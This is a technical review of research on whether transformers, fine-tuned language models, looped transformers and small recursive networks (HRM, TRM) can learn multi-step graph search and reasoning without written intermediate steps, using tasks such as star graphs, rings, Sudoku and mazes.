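The mix of training graphs has a large effect on whether a network learns to search. One way to measure that effect is to train only on graphs that need the same number of steps, as Xu and colleagues did with star graphs. In a star graph, the start has *k* branches of *m* further nodes each, and the goal is the last node of one branch. The seven-node graph in the first section has *k* = 2 and *m* = 3.

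### Why the task defeated earlier networks

The task comes from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, where a transformer and Mamba, a network that carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention, both picked the right branch no more often than chance. The paper's explanation is that once the network has learned to read each later node off a single edge, those nodes no longer train it to trace a branch, and only the first node still does. The network easily learned to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, because every node was then one lookup away.

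In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with two million graphs, branches of four steps and eleven training runs for each number of branches from two to five. No run succeeded, and none succeeded when the network had to predict only the first node. The easy later nodes therefore neither confuse the network nor help it predict the first one.

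Frydenlund also found heavy overfitting. With 100 possible node names, even the smallest of these graphs, which has nine nodes, can take more than 10¹⁸ forms, so a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. A network can therefore link a goal to accidental features of its graph. Adding copies of each graph with a different goal reduced this problem, but the standard network, in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens, still never learned the task.

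A network in which every token attends to every other did learn it, and extra layers helped a good deal. With the added copies, the six-layer version succeeded in 100%, 45%, 18% and 9% of runs for two, three, four and five branches, while a version with more layers succeeded in 100%, 100%, 91% and 100%. Extra layers did not help the standard network. One-way attention makes the task harder because the next edge of a branch may come before or after the current one in the list, and the network needs a separate rule for each case.

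In a second study, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replaced the fixed training set with 100 million freshly generated graphs. An eight-layer network still failed on graphs of nine nodes. It succeeded on small graphs after any of several minor changes to the training:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes
- making the network predict all the remaining nodes of the branch at once
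- choosing the goal from anywhere along the branch
- mixing branches of different lengths

According to Frydenlund, these changes work because they break the task into smaller versions of itself. If the goal can be any node on the branch, some examples need one lookup, others two or three, and each prepares the network for the next. The changes worked even though none of them completely prevented the one-lookup shortcut, so the shortcut was not the obstacle. All of the changes stopped working as the branches grew longer or more numerous.

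In one of Frydenlund's experiments, the networks first had to write out the first and last nodes of every branch as pairs, in sorted order. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The rest began the list with the correct first node but gave the wrong last node for it, although finding the last node only requires following a single chain with no choices. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is rebuilding a branch from shuffled edges, rather than choosing between branches.

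The failure depends on the graph being new each time. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), networks first memorize one large star graph in their parameters and then receive only a goal. These networks found the first node on paths of 6 to 10 steps. Even without feedback on later nodes during training, they reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. One possible reason, suggested by the title, is that nodes on the same branch end up with related vectors, so the network can compare positions instead of tracing edges, as on the grids of Roy and Saparov. Star graphs given in the prompt remain a common test for new training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), for example, uses 200,000 of them. Frydenlund argues against this practice because such small changes to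 the task determine the result.

### Skill, and a signal that is all or nothing

Xu and colleagues ask for only the first node, and they train a separate network for every combination of *k* and *m*. No network sees an easier version of its own task. Because guessing among the start's neighbours is right more often when there are fewer branches, they convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

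A skill of 1 means perfect accuracy, and 0 means the same accuracy as guessing. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. Skill can be negative, for example when a network names nodes that are not adjacent to the start.

They tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They counted a model as having learned a number of steps if its accuracy with at least one of these numbers of branches was so high that guessing would reach it less than once in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, a model needs 26 correct answers, while guessing gives ten on average. They started at *m* = 3 steps and raised *m* by one until a model failed with all five numbers of branches.

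Training at a single *m* gives a network very little signal for learning the lookups one at a time. If a branch runs from the start through *a*, *b* and *c* to the goal, then *m* = 4. Looking up the goal's neighbour finds *c*, and a second lookup finds *b*. Neither node is next to the start, so the network still has to guess, and its error is as large as with no lookups. The error falls only once a third lookup reaches *a*. Training favours changes that reduce the error, so it favours the first two lookups only if the third is already in place.

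The training curves are consistent with this. The network first learns to name some neighbour of the start, which brings its accuracy to 1/*k*. Its accuracy then either jumps to nearly perfect or stays at 1/*k* while it memorizes the training graphs. As it memorizes, its error continues to fall on those graphs but rises on new ones.

### Three steps at every size

The smallest model is a transformer with eight layers, one attention head and a width of 128, or 1.6 million parameters. It learned three-step graphs with two to five branches perfectly, but did not learn four-step graphs at all. Its success on three-step graphs is consistent with the earlier reports of complete failure, although Xu and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Frydenlund's failures and the original experiments all involved graphs with at least four steps.

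They then enlarged the network in one respect at a time and left everything else as it was:

| Network | Skill at 3 steps, with 2, 3, 4 and 5 branches | Skill at 3 steps, with 10 branches | Best skill at 4 steps, any number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, width 128, 1 head | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| 16 layers | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 32 layers | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
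| Width 256 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Width 512 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 heads | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| 4 heads | 0.93, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| 8 heads | 1.00, 0.75, 1.00, −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

No variant came close to learning four steps. The original network's eight layers were already enough for four lookups in a row, so it did not need more. The first rows show that extra layers did not make the strategy easier to find either.

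The largest variants did worse than the original on three-step graphs with five branches. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so the drop must come from training. Xu and colleagues suspect optimization difficulties. They kept the learning rate at its default, and a rate that suits a width of 128 may not suit 512. The sweep is therefore better evidence about enlarging a network under fixed training settings than about the best result a network of each size could reach.

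The networks in the ten-branch column failed differently, at a step before search. Their skill of −0.04 corresponds to an accuracy of about 6%, below the 10% that picking a neighbour at random would give, so they often failed to name a neighbour of the start.

The fixed training set is another reason for doubt. The small network was trained on the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times each, and it memorized them. With new graphs throughout training, memorizing would have been useless, and the network might eventually have learned the search. Two other settings could have held it back. Xu and colleagues place the question after the graph, but Frydenlund found that standard networks do better when the question comes first. Xu and colleagues also train with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, whereas Frydenlund had to turn dropout off in the attention layers.

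None of the three objections applies to Frydenlund's second study, which used fresh graphs, put the question first and had no dropout. The standard network still failed at four steps. His network was narrower, with a width of 64, and he trained it on 100 million graphs, about a ninth of the number Saparov and colleagues used for graphs of 41 nodes. A much longer run might still succeed, but the limit between three and four steps is clearly not an accident of one small data set.

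### Pretrained models with shrinking training sets

Xu and colleagues next fine-tuned pretrained language models, which means training them further, on the same task. They used four models from Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The names of the Qwen models include their size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Training graphs | Most steps learned | Numbers of branches solved at that many steps |
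|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Even the 7-billion-parameter model easily handled ten branches of three steps, so size and pretraining help with breadth. But the number of steps models can handle rises only from three to five over an enormous range of sizes. The number of nodes cannot explain this limit, because GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph with two branches of six steps and solved a 31-node graph with ten branches of three.

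The larger models reached more steps despite being trained on less data, so the experiment probably understates what size contributes. It is unknown how far GPT-4o would get with 100,000 graphs.

Xu and colleagues say their training sets were small because of the cost of fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that more data might raise the limit. They think data alone is unlikely to remove it, because performance drops from perfect to guessing when *m* rises by one step and because more data did not help the open Qwen models. The sudden drop is weak evidence, since an all-or-nothing signal produces one wherever the limit lies, and more data could move the drop without making it more gradual. The Qwen models trained on more data were also smaller, and the published comparisons do not vary the amount of data for any single model.

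In the last column of the table, success varies irregularly with the number of branches. Qwen 3-32B solved five-step graphs with four and five branches but guessed with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. A hard limit on the number of steps should not produce this pattern. It looks more like training found the strategy in some runs and missed it in others, as in Frydenlund's repeated runs. Xu and colleagues publish one skill value for each combination, and a few more attempts at six steps could have moved a model's limit by one.

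OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, its March 2026 model, so Xu and colleagues put three solved examples in each prompt and switched off the model's hidden reasoning. GPT-5.4's skill, averaged over the five numbers of branches, was 0.99 at four steps, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. It passed the threshold at seven steps and failed at eight. The decline was more gradual than the drop after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues treat seven steps as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn, because fine-tuning did at least as well as solved examples for every other model they tested.

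Without solved examples, they credit GPT-5.4 with only five steps, but it came close at six. Its skill at six steps was positive for all five numbers of branches, ranging from 0.10 to 0.23, but always below the threshold, sometimes only just. With ten branches it answered about 25 of 100 graphs correctly, one short of the threshold. Five positive results are very unlikely to be luck. A test that pooled them would have credited the model with six steps, so the limits depend somewhat on the rule for counting.

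### Running a strategy that training cannot find

Xu and colleagues separate a model's ability to discover a strategy when trained on final answers alone from its ability to execute a strategy it already has. To compare the two, they took the models they had fine-tuned on the hardest graphs each could solve and tested them, without further training, on graphs of three to ten steps.

After training only on five steps, the best models did better than chance on up to eight. The same models learned nothing when trained directly on six steps. (Xu and colleagues put GPT-4o's limit four steps beyond its training graphs, which would be nine if those graphs had five steps, but they give eight as the overall maximum.) The success was partial, since skill declined as the graphs got deeper, but it shows that the models were capable of longer searches than they could learn from scratch.

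The models trained on four or five steps were also nearly perfect on three-step graphs, so they must have learned to stop at a neighbour of the start. If they had only learned to go back a fixed number of edges from the goal, the shortcut mentioned in the first section, they would have gone past the right node on these shorter graphs.

Qwen 2.5-7B, by contrast, did not extrapolate even to four steps after training on three, the shallowest graphs in the test. In 95% of its errors it named a later node on the correct branch, as the fixed rule would. Xu and colleagues interpret such errors as the result of a correct algorithm running out of steps, but for this model a rule that was never general explains them just as well. Larger models made fewer errors of this kind, which Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute to the models learning several strategies at once.

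The small transformer's attention weights suggest how it solves three-step graphs. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the last token's attention to edges fell on the path between the goal and the start. In the failed networks this share was close to 1/*k*, as it would be if all edges received equal attention. In successful networks with three or more branches it was substantially higher. In those with four or five, the earlier layers attended to the goal and the later ones to edges nearer the start, which is the backward tracing described in the first section. With two branches the share stayed near one half even in the successful network, which may have worked by elimination.

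The task is almost always easy when models are trained to write out the intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the branch backwards from the goal and stop at the start's neighbour, so that each node is one lookup from the last. All the Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates, even with branches of 20 steps. At their batch sizes, that is roughly 640 graphs for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and 160 for the larger ones. The small transformer took longer, but it also solved 20-step graphs with every number of branches except ten. Xu and colleagues care about the difference between searching with and without written steps because people can monitor a model's reasoning only if the model has to write it down.

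Xu and colleagues also tried to train the network to search without writing out the steps. After the small transformer had learned to write the whole branch, they removed the first written node, trained it again, removed the next, and continued until only the answer was left. With two branches, the network then solved six-step graphs in a single pass, twice its previous limit. The same 1.6 million parameters can thus hold a strategy that training on answers alone does not find. With three or more branches, the method got no further than three steps, which they attribute to the network's size. A small network may solve two-branch graphs by elimination, so this is good evidence of hidden capacity only for the easiest kind of graph.

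### Mixed difficulty

The successes of Saparov and colleagues with 20-step lookaheads look less surprising because their training graphs included every lookahead from one upwards. A network that could do only one lookup already reduced its error on some of those graphs, and each further step extended a method that was already reducing error. Xu and colleagues explain the difference this way, and Frydenlund gave much the same explanation a year earlier.

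*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, published in October 2026, tests the idea on a larger scale with Qwen3-0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size of the largest Qwen model above. The graphs are written as English sentences with invented words, and the deepest ones have two branches of equal length. Training started with lookaheads of one to eight, and the maximum rose by eight whenever the model reached 98% accuracy on recent examples. The model ended with 98% accuracy on new problems with lookaheads of up to 256. When it trained on the full range from the start, with the same compute, accuracy stayed at about 45%.

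A mix of easy and hard problems can also fail if the hard ones are hard enough, and the order of training then matters. Smaller increases in lookahead also worked better. Training stalled at a maximum lookahead of 128 with increases of 64, and at 192 with increases of 32, but it reached 256 with increases of 8 or 16. None of these experiments trained a model at one fixed lookahead, so they do not contradict the limit of five steps. They show that the limit comes from the training method, not the Qwen architecture.

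Larger models learned to search further under a curriculum, whereas size made no visible difference in the sweep by Saparov and colleagues. The Pythia models are language models of different sizes trained on the same text. After about 10²¹ operations of curriculum training each, those with 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters had mastered lookaheads of 9, 44, 58 and 94, respectively.

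Progress slowed in every model, and the fitted curves level off at 51, 82 and 235 for the three larger ones. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model had reached only 133. Factors other than size also affect the limit. The fitted limit for Qwen3-0.6B is 324, far above that of the larger 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but it falls to about 120 if Qwen3-0.6B starts from random parameters instead of pretrained ones.

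## Looped and ordinary transformers on multi-step tasks

Several networks in the last section had enough layers for a longer chain of lookups, but did not learn one when trained on answers alone. A looped transformer may learn such a chain more easily, because once its block has learned a lookup, it can use that lookup on every loop. Like the recurrent maze networks, a looped transformer can also run for extra steps after training.

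If *h*₀ stands for the input vectors and *f* for the repeated block, a looped transformer computes

*h*ᵣ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ᵣ), for *r* = 0, 1, …, *R* − 1

A block of *L* layers that runs *R* times has an effective depth of *L* × *R*. After the last loop, an output layer produces the answer. Training usually computes the error of this answer and backpropagates it through every loop, then updates the shared parameters using the sum of the gradients from each loop.

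Repeating a block many times can make training unstable. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets some of the block's weights to zero at the start of training, so that each loop initially leaves the vectors unchanged. With the usual random start, five seeds of the same network gave very different results. Running extra loops after training let some of these networks solve longer problems, but often also made their answers worse.

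### Four layers looped four times, or sixteen layers

Suppose a layer has about 800,000 parameters, as in the transformers that Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained for *Inside the Loop*. A four-layer block looped four times then has two natural rivals:

| Network | Parameters | Layers applied in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 separate layers | 3.2 million | 4 |
| 4 layers looped 4 times | 3.2 million | 16 |
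| 16 separate layers | 12.9 million | 16 |

The looped network has as many parameters as the network with four separate layers but does four times as much arithmetic, so if it does better, the extra steps were useful. It has the same depth as the network with 16 separate layers but a quarter of the parameters. The 16-layer network could in principle copy the looped network's block four times and do the same computation, so if the looped network still does better, the reason must lie in training.

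Sesodia and colleagues made both comparisons on permutation traversal. The prompt lists the edges of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the network has to name the node a given number of hops from a start. Training began with one hop and gradually widened to 1 to 15 hops, the same range as the test. A network counted as solving the task if it was at least 80% accurate at every number of hops. The four-layer network looped four times solved it in two of five seeds. No ordinary network solved it at any depth from 2 to 32 layers.

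With eight loops, the same block solved the task in all five seeds. But the gap to an ordinary network of equal depth depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters:

| Learning rate | 4 layers looped 8 times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 seeds | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Ordinary networks could also learn the task, but looping thus made it learnable over a wider range of settings. Weight sharing may not be the only reason, because the looped networks also received a learned signal for each loop and the zero starting weights that Kohli and colleagues use, while the ordinary ones kept the default starting weights. A 32-layer ordinary network with gentler starting weights might also have learned the task at the faster learning rate.

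On the 16-node ring, 15 hops forward is the same as one hop backward, so no question needs more than eight steps. Sesodia and colleagues removed this shortcut by using a 32-node ring. There, the looped network learned the first six hops in one of three seeds and at most one hop in each of the other two. The ordinary network learned one hop in all three seeds.

Sesodia and colleagues also trained probes to read the intermediate nodes from the network's vectors. With a two-layer block looped 16 times, the probes could read about one more node after each loop in most seeds. An eight-layer block looped four times took several hops per loop. In the ordinary network, at the learning rate where it succeeded, the probes could read the nodes only in the last few layers. To test whether the looped network relies on these nodes, the researchers replaced its internal state with the state from a question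 that had a different starting node. If they did this late enough, the network finished the other question's walk and gave that question's answer.

These networks walk along the ring, whereas the transformers of Saparov and colleagues merged increasingly large sets. If each layer doubled the reach, a few layers could in principle cover eight hops, but no network with an effective depth of eight or less learned the task.

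### Tasks that need depth but few parameters

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, made both kinds of comparison before Sesodia and colleagues did. One task was the pointer-following task from the discussion of logarithmic depth, with sequences of 256 letters and 16 or 32 hops. Another was adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers in one pass. They looped small blocks to match the effective depth of an ordinary network, which was 12 layers for addition and six for pointer following.

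| Separate layers | Adding 32 numbers, no looping | Looped to depth 12 | Following 32 hops, no looping | Looped to depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 49.0% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 99.5% | 59.4% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 96.6% | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| Full depth | 100.0% | | 99.6% | |

A single layer looped six times follows 32 pointers as well as six separate layers do. Because the ordinary networks were already almost perfect, these tasks could not have shown an advantage for looping at equal depth. A third task, chains of arithmetic modulo 7, left more room for improvement. Eight separate layers and one layer looped eight times both solved 73.2% of the problems, while one layer used once solved 24.5%. None of these tests used longer chains than training did.

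### Facts stored in the wrong layers

Kohli and colleagues put the facts in the network's parameters instead of the prompt. To answer who is married to the performer of "Imagine", a network has to recall John Lennon and then his wife. An ordinary transformer may have stored the marriage only in its early layers, which the signal has already passed by the time the network identifies Lennon. A looped transformer sends the signal through the same layers again.

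In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities and on questions that combine two of the facts. Five percent of the facts never appeared in a two-step question during training. Neither a four-layer network without looping nor an ordinary eight-layer network could combine these facts at all. The four-layer network learned to combine them when its layers were looped twice, and with four loops it learned in about 2,000 passes through the data instead of 7,000.

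A second experiment used longer chains over 200 entities. Each question gave a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and training added a hop whenever the network reached 95% accuracy. Ordinary four-layer networks learned chains of only two or three hops. Ordinary networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers did better, but not as well as looped networks of equal effective depth, and they failed on chains longer than those they had learned. A four-layer block trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, and it solved chains of up to 24 hops when given extra loops at test time.

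Part of that gain came from training the better networks on longer chains. When Kohli and colleagues trained every network on chains of up to 12 hops, a block trained with six loops reached 14 hops at test time and one trained with eight loops reached 19. Using blocks of six or eight layers, or training with a maximum of 12 or 16 loops, did not consistently improve extrapolation, measured as the ratio of the longest chain a network could solve to the longest it had learned.

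On an earlier version of the data, networks seemed to extrapolate much further, solving chains of 80 hops after training on up to 40. Kohli and colleagues then swapped parts of the internal state while a network answered a 60-hop question. They found that its answer depended mainly on the last few relations, which were often enough to determine the answer in that data set. They rebuilt the data so that each relation pairs every entity with a different one, which removed the shortcut and most of the apparent depth.

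### Predicting a cellular automaton

Looping helped less on a task where the network first has to discover the rule. *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026) used a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A hidden rule sets each cell's next value from the current values of that cell and the two cells on each side. There are about 4.3 billion such rules, and the test rules never appeared in training. The network sees ten successive rows and has to predict the row one to four steps ahead without writing out the rows in between.

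They trained a separate network for each number of steps ahead. Four-layer transformers predicted the next row correctly 95% of the time, the row after that 40% of the time, and rows three and four steps ahead less than 25% of the time. Adding layers improved accuracy most. Accuracy at one and two steps levelled off after four to six layers, while at three steps it rose until about 12 layers. Four-step prediction stayed poor even with 16 layers. Wider vectors made little difference at any distance.

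Rodkin and colleagues then let the four-layer transformer repeat each layer up to four times, with a learned rule for stopping, a method called Adaptive Computation Time. This greatly improved two-step prediction but did not solve three or four steps. Repeating each layer a fixed three times did at least as well, so the gain came from the repetition rather than the stopping rule. In their overall ranking, an ordinary twelve-layer transformer beat the four-layer one that applied each layer three times. Separate layers therefore did better than repeated ones at equal depth, the reverse of the result on the ring. One possible reason is that inferring a rule and applying it are different jobs, which separate layers can divide between them.

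When Rodkin and colleagues trained the four-layer transformer to write out each intermediate row, it was more than 90% accurate at all four distances.

### Only one of these tasks has branches

None of the tasks so far tests search. On the ring and in the pointer task, every node leads to exactly one next node. Kohli and colleagues' questions specify the relation to follow at each hop, and the automaton's rule fixes the next row. Addition and arithmetic require many steps, but the network never has to abandon one route for another. Success on these tasks shows that a network can repeat a step that depends on the previous step's result, which search also requires.

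*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) trained a single looped layer to decide whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another. The paths in training had one to five hops, and the network ran for five to eight loops. An attention mask blocks attention between nodes that have no edge between them, so information can travel only one edge per loop. The network answers correctly once it has run for as many loops as the path has hops, but with one loop fewer it does no better than guessing.

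The tests used paths of up to 12 hops. With a width of 128, the looped network solved every path of up to eight hops but did no better than guessing at ten. An ordinary transformer with about four times as many parameters scored 77% at six hops and did no better than guessing from eight onwards. If its layers are the same size as the looped one, its parameter count implies about six layers, and with this mask six layers cannot carry information further than six hops. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for the value of adding steps at test time than for any advantage of looping at equal depth.

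The looped network also improved with width, solving 84% of ten-hop questions at a width of 256 and, depending on the seed, 88% to 100% at 384. No version solved 12-hop questions, however many loops it ran. A general procedure for spreading a mark from node to node would have solved those too.

Chen also tested training that rewards a correct answer after every loop. After one loop, information has crossed only one edge, so a network should only be able to guess about a 12-hop path. But the networks trained this way scored 65% to 69%. Chen suggests that they relied on statistical cues such as the density of the graph, much like the degree heuristic that Ye and colleagues found. Even with enough loops, these networks guessed on ten-hop paths, whereas networks trained only on the final answer did not.

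Even reachability tests only part of search. The network can follow all branches at once, and it reports only whether a path exists, without choosing a first move. The mask also gives it the edges, which transformers otherwise have to find in a shuffled list. Chen's other two tasks have no competing routes. In one, the network evaluates a nested true-or-false expression, and the looped network came within two percentage points of an ordinary one with over six times as many parameters. In the other, the network works out how two people are related from a shuffled list of family facts, some of them irrelevant. Both kinds of network were right on only about 60% of chains of family relations longer than those in training.

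### Running past the trained number of loops

The main weakness of looped transformers is overthinking, which also affected the recurrent maze networks. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer after each loop. The gap grew to a peak and then shrank steadily for both short and long chains. The peak was lower for longer chains, so their answers were more likely to become wrong with further loops.

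They tested three remedies. The first was to draw a new number of loops between two and eight for every training batch. This slowed the decline and let networks learn longer chains, but on equal training data it did not take them further than a fixed eight loops. The second was to stop once the output barely changed between loops. This often ended the run too early, because the output could stop changing while the probabilities were still spread over many answers. Kohli and colleagues therefore also required the probabilities to be concentrated on few answers, which gave longer chains more loops and improved accuracy.

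The third remedy, feeding the input back in on every loop, had been essential for mazes, but Kohli and colleagues found that it did not solve the problem here. This may be because a maze network's input contains the whole maze, while most of the information these networks need is in their parameters.

Chen's networks held up better, remaining stable for 20 loops on graphs and 24 on nested expressions, well beyond the number in training. Chen varied the number of loops during training and added a gate that starts out keeping about 88% of the previous state on each loop. The gate reduced the differences between seeds on the graph task, but the network without it had almost the same average accuracy after the maximum number of loops. Varying the number of loops in training may therefore explain more of the stability than the gate does.

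Letting the network learn when to stop worked worse. A looped transformer with Adaptive Computation Time ran for about three loops on one-hop graph questions and only about 4.5 on questions with eight or more hops, where it guessed. The training objective penalized extra loops, which favored stopping early.

### What an extra loop is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of separate layers is recovered by looping. The researchers trained 116 language models on web text, all with an effective depth of 20 layers. The first two and last two layers are separate, and the 16 in between are one block of 16/*r* layers repeated *r* times, where *r* is 1, 2, 4 or 8. Models of equal width need almost the same arithmetic per token, but the looped ones have fewer parameters.

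They fitted one formula to the loss of all these models, in which the looped block counts as

*r*^φ × (its number of parameters)

φ would be 1 if repeating a block *r* times were as good as having *r* separate blocks, and 0 if the extra loops added nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, so the parameters of a block looped four times count about 1.9 times instead of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. A later run with about 20 times the largest training budget in the sweep showed a similar gap.

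The exponent fell to 0.38 when training traced errors back through only the last few loops, a common way to save computation, and rose to 0.65 when several parallel streams of vectors connected the loops.

These figures measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can search. Saunshi and colleagues found that, in models of up to a billion parameters, looped models predicted text worse than ordinary ones of equal depth but came close to them on reasoning benchmarks and sometimes did better. On the ring of 16 nodes, at the fastest learning rate, the looped network beat one with eight times its parameters, which would require an exponent above 1 in the formula.

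## Small recursive networks on Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

Looped networks needed fewer parameters on rings, chains and sums, but those tasks never required a network to choose between alternatives. Hard Sudoku puzzles do, at least for a conventional solver. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network called HRM, with 27 million parameters, on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 55% of new puzzles, while an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none. Later studies have changed or removed parts of HRM to find out where its advantage comes from.

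### The puzzles

Sudoku-Extreme consists of 9 × 9 grids that are unusually hard for people and programs. Tdoku, a fast solver that uses logic to avoid guessing, still retracts an average of 22 guesses per puzzle, compared with 0.45 on a recent handmade collection. The training set has 1,000 puzzles and the test set about 423,000. An answer counts as correct only if all 81 cells are right.

Maze-Hard has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes, each 30 × 30 squares with a shortest route longer than 110 steps. The network has to mark a shortest route. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, a solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

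### Two states and sixteen rounds

HRM keeps two sets of vectors, a low-level state *z*_L and a high-level state *z*_H, each updated by its own four-layer transformer module. The low-level module computes a new *z*_L from both states and the puzzle *x*. After two of these updates, the high-level module computes a new *z*_H from both states. The network runs this cycle twice, for six module applications in total, and an output layer then produces a complete answer from *z*_H.

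These six applications make up one round. After every round, training compares the answer with the solution and immediately adjusts the parameters. The next round starts from the states that the last one left, but training does not trace errors back into earlier rounds. Even within a round, it traces them only through the last update of each module. This keeps memory use low however long the network runs. Wang and colleagues justify using only the last updates by assuming that the states have almost stopped changing by that point.

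An extra output estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. During training, the network usually moves on to another puzzle once the estimate for stopping is higher, and it runs for at most 16 rounds. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the network averages fewer than two rounds per Sudoku in training but always uses all 16 in testing. With 16 rounds, its effective depth is 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers.

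Jolicoeur-Martineau doubted that the states settle after so few updates, and found that they were still changing well after the point where HRM assumes they have stopped. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops the assumption and the second module. It also gives the two states a simpler interpretation. The high-level state is a draft answer, *y*, which the output layer can turn into a filled grid at any time. The other state, *z*, holds working notes that do not correspond to a grid. A single two-layer network *f* updates both:

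*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), six times

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

The network does one of the two jobs depending on whether the input includes the puzzle *x*. TRM runs this sequence three times per round and traces errors back through all of the third run. It then compares the draft with the solution, as HRM does, and estimates a single probability that the draft is correct, which determines when it stops. One round applies 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers, and 16 rounds apply 672.

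### Scores and sizes

For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau also built a version that replaces attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which mixes information between the 81 cells using a fixed set of learned weights.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
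| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM with MLP | 5 million on Sudoku, 19 million on the rest | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The ordinary transformer has eight layers and the same training setup as HRM but does far fewer steps of computation, so the first two rows do not show whether looping or depth made the difference. Wang and colleagues also trained the networks on the full Sudoku collection of 3.8 million puzzles, which helped both but widened the gap between them. The eight-layer transformer solved 16.9%, while HRM was nearly perfect. Making the transformer wider did not help, and making it deeper helped only up to a point.

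Other groups have run TRM and gotten similar but not identical results. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 84.1% on Sudoku-Extreme and 84.7% on Maze-Hard with the public code. A control version with untied weights reached only 69.8% on Sudoku.

### Smaller networks that did better

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) provide the clearest test of looping at equal depth. They turned a feed-forward network of 42 separate blocks into a TRM one change at a time, training each version on Sudoku-Extreme.

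| Network | Parameters | Layers applied | Training puzzles solved | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 separate blocks | 105.6 million | 42 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks looped 21 times | 5 million | 42 | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| Same, with 16 supervised rounds | 5 million | 672 | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| Same, with two states | 5 million | 672 | 99.3% | 76.5% |
| Same, with learned stopping in training | 5 million | 672 | 82.2% | 84.8% |

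The first two networks do the same amount of arithmetic and fit the training puzzles equally well, but the smaller one solves more than twelve times as many new puzzles. The large network has enough parameters to memorize the training puzzles, so it could fit them without learning a method that works on others. The third row changes the depth and the supervision, so both may have contributed to the jump to 74.7%. Learned stopping lowers training accuracy but raises test accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the network moving on from easy puzzles early, before it overfits them.

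Jolicoeur-Martineau also found that larger versions of TRM did worse on Sudoku-Extreme. Doubling the number of layers from two to four, while halving the updates of *z* to keep the depth similar, doubled the parameters to 10 million and cut accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. A version with separate networks for *y* and *z* also had 10 million parameters and reached 82.4%. She suspects that the larger networks overfit because there were only 1,000 training puzzles, but says she has no theory to support this. The pattern may not hold with more data.

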